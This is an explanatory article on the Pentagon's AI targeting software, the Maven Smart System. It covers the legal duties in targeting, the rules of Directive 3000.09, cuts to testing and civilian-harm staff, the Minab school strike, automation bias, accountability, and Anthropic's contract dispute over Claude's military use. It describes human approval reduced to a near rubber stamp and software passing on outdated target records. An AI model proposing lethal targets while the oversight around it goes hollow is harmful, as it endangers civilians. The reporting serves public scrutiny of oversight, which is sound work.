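The law of armed conflict places three main duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian buildings. Proportionality requires them to call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military and to limit the harm around it. These duties are the same whether a staff officer or an algorithm proposed the target. Precautions matter most for MSS because what is feasible depends on the time and information available.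 Faster software could give staff time for more checks, or commanders could use that time to strike more targets.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. MSS falls outside this definition because it fires nothing and, according to the Pentagon, a person selects every target. Even if lawyers treated MSS and the missile it recommends as a single weapon, it would probably not need senior review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. These may find, track and prioritize targets, which is much of what MSS does, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage.

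The exemption assumes that the operator really decides. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or the number of sources an operator must check.

### Fewer people to check the software

Feinberg promised rigorous testing of MSS in a March 2026 memo, but the Pentagon had already shrunk the office that tests major weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff.

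In 2025, the Trump administration also ended a Pentagon program meant to protect civilians, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The program began in 2022 and called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and to study the risks to them before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though nobody can test that claim. Central Command, which runs the war with Iran, went from ten people working on civilian harm to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

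Making MSS a program of record may help with training. Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS had no formal training because it lacked that status, which the services require before they take on such work. Tens of thousands of people had therefore started using targeting software before the military had a standard way to teach them its weaknesses. Probasco also worried that the extra structure could stifle the innovation that had made MSS popular.

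Congress has so far mostly asked questions. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization law requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee the AI models it uses. The team could examine a detection model or a language model on its own, but it might miss problems that arise only when staff use several models together under pressure. In March 2026, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about a deadly strike on an Iranian school. The House members asked whether MSS had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Democrats were the minority in both chambers, so they could not force an answer.

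### What the Pentagon will not discuss

The Pentagon has declined to answer basic questions about MSS. DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether making MSS a program of record might disrupt their work. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they expected no problems. Six others, including Central Command, referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir also referred reporters to the Pentagon.

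Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy that knew which sources MSS used, or what caused its models to make errors, could hide from it more easily. But the Pentagon gave the same reason for not answering when DefenseScoop asked how the new transition differed from NGA Maven's in 2023, and it is hard to see how an answer would have helped Iran. The former senior defense official who criticized Stanley's demonstration pointed out that Hegseth was posting videos of strikes every day. The official also said the administration was missing a chance to educate Americans about the responsible use of AI in war when many people were making assumptions about autonomous weapons.

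Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, wanted closer scrutiny of Palantir's political ties. She noted that the company's chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president, but she did not offer evidence that this relationship had affected any decision about MSS.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The best-documented case of civilian harm with a reported link to MSS happened on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

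The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. Its civilian use was visible online. The school had its own website, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

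According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school was the missiles' intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

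Press accounts of how the school became a target rely largely on unnamed sources. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but strike planners did not see the note because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that MSS then included it among the sites recommended for attack that day, EconoTimes reported. They also said that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts.

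Semafor's earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted sources who blamed people and outdated information, which seemed to clear the software. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since software can recommend a target because people failed to update a record. Neither account describes a detection model mistaking a school for a naval base. If Bloomberg's sources are right, MSS presented an old human error as a current recommendation.

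The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told CNN the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by October 26, but the Pentagon had not announced one when EconoTimes reported his request on October 23.

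### Human approval at high speed

Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Pentagon officials say the same. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. No published account contradicts his assessment.

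Most critics accept that a person approves each strike, but object that the person may have too little time, or too little reason, to disagree with the software. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine automation bias. Bloomberg's sources described something like it at Central Command, saying some staff trusted MSS's recommendations too much. MSS had also cut the time needed to compile a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

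An Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system proposed in Gaza and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval," according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. His account shows that a military can require human approval and still get very little human judgment, but it does not show that US staff worked the same way.

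However, more time alone might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers who relied on outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. To catch the error, they needed to compare old and new satellite images or look at public information about the site.

Staff may also have ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts and that people disregarded repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The New Arab's account does not identify the platform as MSS. If the sources are right, this would weaken the Pentagon's defense, which relies on people to catch the software's mistakes.

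### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can protect civilians by making strikes more accurate. The changes made after Minab illustrate how this could work. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. MSS can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets.

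These checks address the error at Minab quite directly. But MSS cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error can remain there until a person fixes it. The Pentagon also has not published results showing whether the changes work.

The record from Project Maven's early years does not support the claim that AI made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that the models introduced in Somalia in December 2017 reduced civilian harm there, and found that harm increased. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the deaths. But the first Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that year and was carrying out more of them, so civilian deaths might have risen without Maven. The models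 analyzed also predate MSS.

During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

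The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was treating the people inside as a threat, and a more accurate detection model would not have prevented it. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. Better detection can therefore put more civilians at risk if the military does not get equally good at identifying the people it detects.

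### Who answers for an error

The people who plan and order an attack are legally responsible for it, as is their government. Software has no legal duties. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied this standard to Minab, arguing that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under that argument, the military as a whole is responsible, whichever person or system introduced the error.

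Holding an individual responsible is harder. Convicting someone of attacking a civilian building generally requires proof that the person knew it was civilian, or at least had good reason to know. At Minab, the analyst who knew about the changes did not choose the target, and the people who chose it may never have seen the analyst's note. Staff could blame the database, while its managers could say that staff should have checked it. Someone who dismissed one of the reported alerts would be easier to hold responsible than someone who never received one.

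Investigators may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who was standing a few meters from a parked car that US forces hit. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian, and in January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence.

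When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then undermined that answer by saying the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says none has examined the technology used to choose the target.

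MSS could make such questions easier to answer. Because it moves each target through a single workflow, it could record who proposed the target, which sources they used and who approved it. The older methods would leave much messier records. But these records help only if investigators examine them, and the public learns of the findings only if the Pentagon releases them.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that after grave harm to civilians, the military should have to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Central Command tightened its procedures after Minab without such a rule, but it decided for itself what to change, and the public still has not seen the investigation. A mandatory pause would hinder the military during a war, but an independent audit could go ahead while operations continued.

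### The dispute over Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic, one of the companies whose models ran in MSS, tried to limit how the military used Claude. Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that Claude was part of MSS when the war with Iran began.

Accounts of what Claude did there conflict. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) likewise cautioned against treating Claude as the system behind Central Command's decisions, since Claude was one part of the larger MSS. The difference between a "target" and a "point of interest" may be small in practice if busy staff accept most of what the system shows them.

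The dispute grew out of another operation, in January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters, according to Fortune (2026). The argument then turned to whether Anthropic could write limits on Claude's use into its contracts.

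Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and Anthropic sued that month. Contractors warned that removing Claude from classified work could take months, according to Particle News. The Pentagon therefore kept using Claude in a war after the designation.

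Both sides had a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. Voters can remove the elected officials who oversee the military but have no such power over a software company. A supplier that could restrict or switch off its product during a war would have power over operations that no law had given it. But companies often set terms for what they sell, and Anthropic was trying to rule out uses that it thought the law didn't restrict enough.

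The dispute also shows how little a supplier can see of how its model is used, since Palantir sat between Anthropic and the military and the operations were classified. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would have had trouble checking whether the military was following them. Palantir and the Pentagon were much better placed to know how staff used Claude, but Palantir had little commercial reason to police its largest customers.

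Anthropic's limits would not have kept Claude out of MSS. A person approves each strike, so the software is not a fully autonomous weapon under Anthropic's terms or Directive 3000.09. The company and the Pentagon fought over weapons that choose their own targets, but neither Anthropic's terms nor the directive specified how carefully a person must check a target that software recommends.
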